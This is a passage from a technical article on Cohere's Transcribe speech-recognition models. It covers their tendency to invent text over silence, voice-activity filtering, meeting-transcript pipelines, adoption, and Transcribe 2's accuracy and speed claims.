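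Zolkepli's test did not include Transcribe, and there seems to be no independent measurement of how often the March model writes text for non-speech audio. Whisper's rates are a poor substitute because they vary too much between tests, even for the same model. Large v3 wrote at least a punctuation mark for every clip in Zolkepli's test, but an earlier study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that it produced text for only 40.3 percent of non-speech inputs.

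The comparison with turbo is still relevant to Transcribe because both have small decoders. Turbo's has four layers and Transcribe's has eight, while Large v3's has 32. Turbo wrote words over room tone about as often as Large v3 and was much more likely to get stuck in a loop. Zolkepli played the models words repeated a known number of times and divided the number of repeats they wrote by the number in the recording. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was 1.0 for Large v3 and 18.3 for turbo. A small decoder is therefore unlikely to protect Transcribe from inventing text. Cohere's sample code limits the length of a loop by stopping after 256 tokens. The software also transcribes each piece of a long recording separately, so an invented phrase can't carry over into the next piece, as it can with Whisper.

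The Malaysian model in the table, like NVIDIA's Canary, was trained partly on recordings without speech. It invented far less, but recovered only 41.1 percent of phrases that people really spoke, compared with 69.8 percent for Large v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so the model had examples of when to write them. The best version wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. Cohere mixed noise into speech, which gives a model no examples of an empty transcript.

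### What voice activity detection can and can't fix

Cohere recommends running a voice activity detector (VAD) or a noise gate before the model. A VAD estimates the probability of speech many times a second. The software sends the model only the stretches of audio where that probability is above a threshold, usually with a small margin on each side. A noise gate is cruder and removes everything below a set loudness.

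If someone starts recording ten minutes before a meeting begins, Transcribe's software cuts the audio of the empty room into at least 17 pieces, and the model may output a sentence that nobody said for each one. Adding a voice activity detector (VAD) prevents this because the decoder then never runs on those pieces.

The VAD threshold has to suit the recording. Rustling paper gets through if it is too low, but if it is too high, the VAD removes a quiet speaker at the far end of the table, and nothing in the transcript shows that words are missing. *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) therefore recommends testing with quiet voices before relying on the filter.

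A VAD also doesn't stop a model from adding words that nobody said while people are talking. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from earnings calls and mark any text from seven recognisers that matched no sound in the audio. Canary 1B, which has the same basic design as Transcribe, added such text in 33.6 percent of the clips. This rate is far higher than in normal use because the team picked the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. A language model rated over 38 percent of Canary's additions as severe, defined as contradicting or changing what the speaker meant.

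The fault also occurs in models without attention-based decoders. NVIDIA's Parakeet, a transducer, invented text in 33.7 percent of the clips, though most of it was short and harmless, such as "you" or "thank you". Some invented text appeared in clips with a word error rate as low as 6.25 percent, so a low error rate on a recording doesn't rule it out.

### When a gap is better than a guess

One participant in the Hacker News discussion argued that how a system fails often matters more than how frequently it fails. A recogniser that guesses at unclear words will sometimes be right, which lowers its WER. But if the text has to be correct, it may be better for the recogniser to write "[unintelligible]" and for a person to listen again.

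WER can't reward this. Suppose a guess has probability p of being right. Writing "[unintelligible]" always costs one error, while guessing costs 1 − p errors on average, so guessing never does worse. Now suppose that a wrong word in the final text does c times as much harm as a gap that someone has to check. Guessing is then the better choice only if

(1 − p) · c < 1, or p > 1 − 1/c

If a wrong word is ten times as bad as a missing one, the model should output a word only when that word is more than 90 percent likely to be right. That threshold seems reasonable for a drug dose or a contract price but far too strict for a searchable archive of training videos.

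Transcribe always writes its best guess. A programmer who runs the weights can read the probability of each token and flag those with low probability for review. This should catch many misheard names, but probably not all invented phrases, since a model can give a common phrase a high probability even when the audio barely supports it.

### From a recording to a meeting transcript

A usable transcript of a meeting takes at least four steps, and the March model performs one of them:

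| Step | Result | Done by Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Speech detection | The stretches in which someone is speaking | No |
| Recognition | The words, with punctuation | Yes |
| Alignment | A start and end time for each word | No |
| Diarization | The stretches that belong to each speaker | No |

Suppose the recogniser returns "Can we start at ten? Yes, that works." Diarization finds that one person speaks until 2.4 seconds and another from 2.6 seconds on. The software can't match the words to the speakers yet because the text has no times. An alignment model uses the text and the audio to estimate when each word was spoken. If "ten" ends at 2.3 seconds and "yes" starts at 2.7, the software can attribute the answer to the second speaker. If the alignment is off by half a second, it could attribute the "yes" to the person who asked the question.

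Whisper users often rely on WhisperX, a package that combines Whisper with separate models for alignment and diarization. One Hacker News user expected someone to build a similar package for Transcribe. The ready-made scripts from uv-scripts instead use Transcribe when someone needs only the words, and a different model, MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize, when the transcript also has to show who spoke and when.

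Even with all four steps, the software labels people only as speaker 1 and speaker 2. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested whether systems can recognise the same person across several meetings, but did not include Transcribe. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had the lowest word error rate in all three recording conditions, averaging 33.7 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. But it was not the best at attributing words to the right person across meetings, so a company that chooses a recogniser for its low word error rate could still end up with worse minutes.

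### Who uses it

Hugging Face counted 530,539 downloads of the March model in one month, as of August 2026. Zolkepli's figures from about the same time are 4.6 million a month for Whisper Large v3, 568,000 for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 and 55,000 for Canary 1B v2. Transcribe was therefore downloaded about as often as Parakeet and roughly a ninth as often as Whisper. Downloads measure use only roughly, because a server that fetches the files at every restart is counted many times, and a company that keeps its own copy may be counted once.

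Dictation apps were among the first to adopt Cohere Transcribe. Whisper Memos' *New Transcription Model* (2026) announced support in April and reported the most noticeable improvement in long or noisy recordings. Cohere also lists apps for Android and Linux. Brown University's computing centre added Transcribe to its transcription service as a beta, alongside Whisper and Qwen3-ASR (Brown CCV, 2026).

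The most prominent partnership is with Superwhisper, a Toronto company whose app lets people dictate emails, messages and instructions for AI agents. BetaKit's *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI* (2026) reported on 29 July that Transcribe would eventually replace Parakeet as the app's basic local model. Nico DiPlacido, who runs Superwhisper's go-to-market work, cited Transcribe's word error rate, size and ability to run on consumer hardware. Running the model on the user's own laptop or phone also keeps recordings out of foreign-owned clouds, which appeals to some businesses. Superwhisper plans to expand its meeting mode, where Transcribe's lack of speaker labels would matter more than it does for dictation.

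In November Cohere previewed a video search feature for Compass, its enterprise search product. Cohere's *Introducing Video Intelligence in Compass* describes how a user can ask when a team agreed to move a launch and get the matching clip with its transcript. This kind of search requires a timestamp for each sentence, which the March model can't produce by itself. Transcribe 2 can, and Cohere made it available to users of Compass and North, its workplace platform, when it announced the model.

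### Transcribe 2 and Nano

The second version comes in two sizes, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. Transcribe 2 has 2 billion parameters, like the March model, and Transcribe 2 Nano has 450 million and is meant for small devices and uses that need a fast response. Both keep the March model's 14 languages and basic design. Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026) summarises the model card, which lists two extra output layers for timestamps. The models can therefore time each word without running the encoder again, and also align an existing transcript with its recording.

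Users no longer have to name the language, though they still can. The model card says the new version handles code-switching well in clips of at least four seconds, so it is unclear how well it handles short replies such as "okay, merci", which are common in meetings and phone calls. Users can also choose between a verbatim transcript, which keeps fillers and repeated words, and a clean one.

Transcribe 2 still does not output speaker labels. In the table of meeting steps, it now covers alignment as well as recognition, but users need other software for diarization.

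Invented text seems to have become much rarer. On HushBench, a test with non-speech audio, Cohere reports a rate of invented text of 0.00 percent for Transcribe 2 and 0.61 percent for Nano. Zolkepli points out that a model that never wrote anything would also score zero on such tests, but Transcribe 2's low error rates on speech make that an unlikely explanation. A test with very quiet voices would be useful, because a tendency to output too little text would show up there first.

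On FLEURS, a set of Wikipedia sentences read aloud, Cohere reports an average error rate over the 14 languages of 2.99 percent for Transcribe 2 and 4.51 percent for Nano. Handy's results for a compressed version of the March model average 6.7 percent. Both new models are probably more accurate than the March model, but Handy may have prepared the texts differently, so these figures don't establish that Transcribe 2 makes less than half as many errors.

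Cohere also claims that the new version makes 30 percent fewer errors in English than the March version and is the most accurate open-weight model on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The leaderboard claim is narrower than in March, when Transcribe was ahead of closed models too. The model card describes the new version as approaching commercial services. If the 30 percent reduction applied to the original eight test sets, the average error rate would fall from 5.42 to about 3.8 percent.

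The new choice of transcript style complicates that comparison. Only half of the eight test sets have reference transcripts that keep repeated words, so using the verbatim style for AMI and the clean style for SPGISpeech would lower the error rate on both without any improvement in recognition. The comparison with the March release is fair only if Cohere used one style throughout.

The speeds are even harder to compare. Cohere advertises 8,700 times real time for Transcribe 2 and 20,000 for Nano, while the March model reached 525 on the leaderboard's A100. Taken at face value, these figures would make Transcribe 2 almost 17 times as fast as the March model, which is the same size and type.

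Different hardware almost certainly explains part of this. An encoder needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each vector it produces. With 1.9 billion parameters and 12.5 vectors a second, the March encoder needs about 47.5 billion operations for each second of audio. At 8,700 times real time, it would need 413 trillion operations a second, but an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion at the usual 16-bit precision. Unless the new encoder needs much less computation per second of audio, Cohere must have used a faster card, several cards or lower precision. Better software could explain much of the rest, since the March model used only about 8 percent of the A100's capacity at its leaderboard speed.

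*Rumble-2-Flash* ('t Hart, 2026) also reports a very high speed, over 7,000 times real time for a model with 500 million parameters, measured on full batches. Nano's figure of 20,000 is almost three times as high, but comparing the two reveals little about which model is faster unless both were measured on the same card with the same batch size.

Transcribe 2 should run on the same computers as the March model. Local Model Watch estimates that it needs 4.8 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on an 8-gigabyte graphics card. The dictation apps Superwhisper, Handy and Spokenly supported it from the start.
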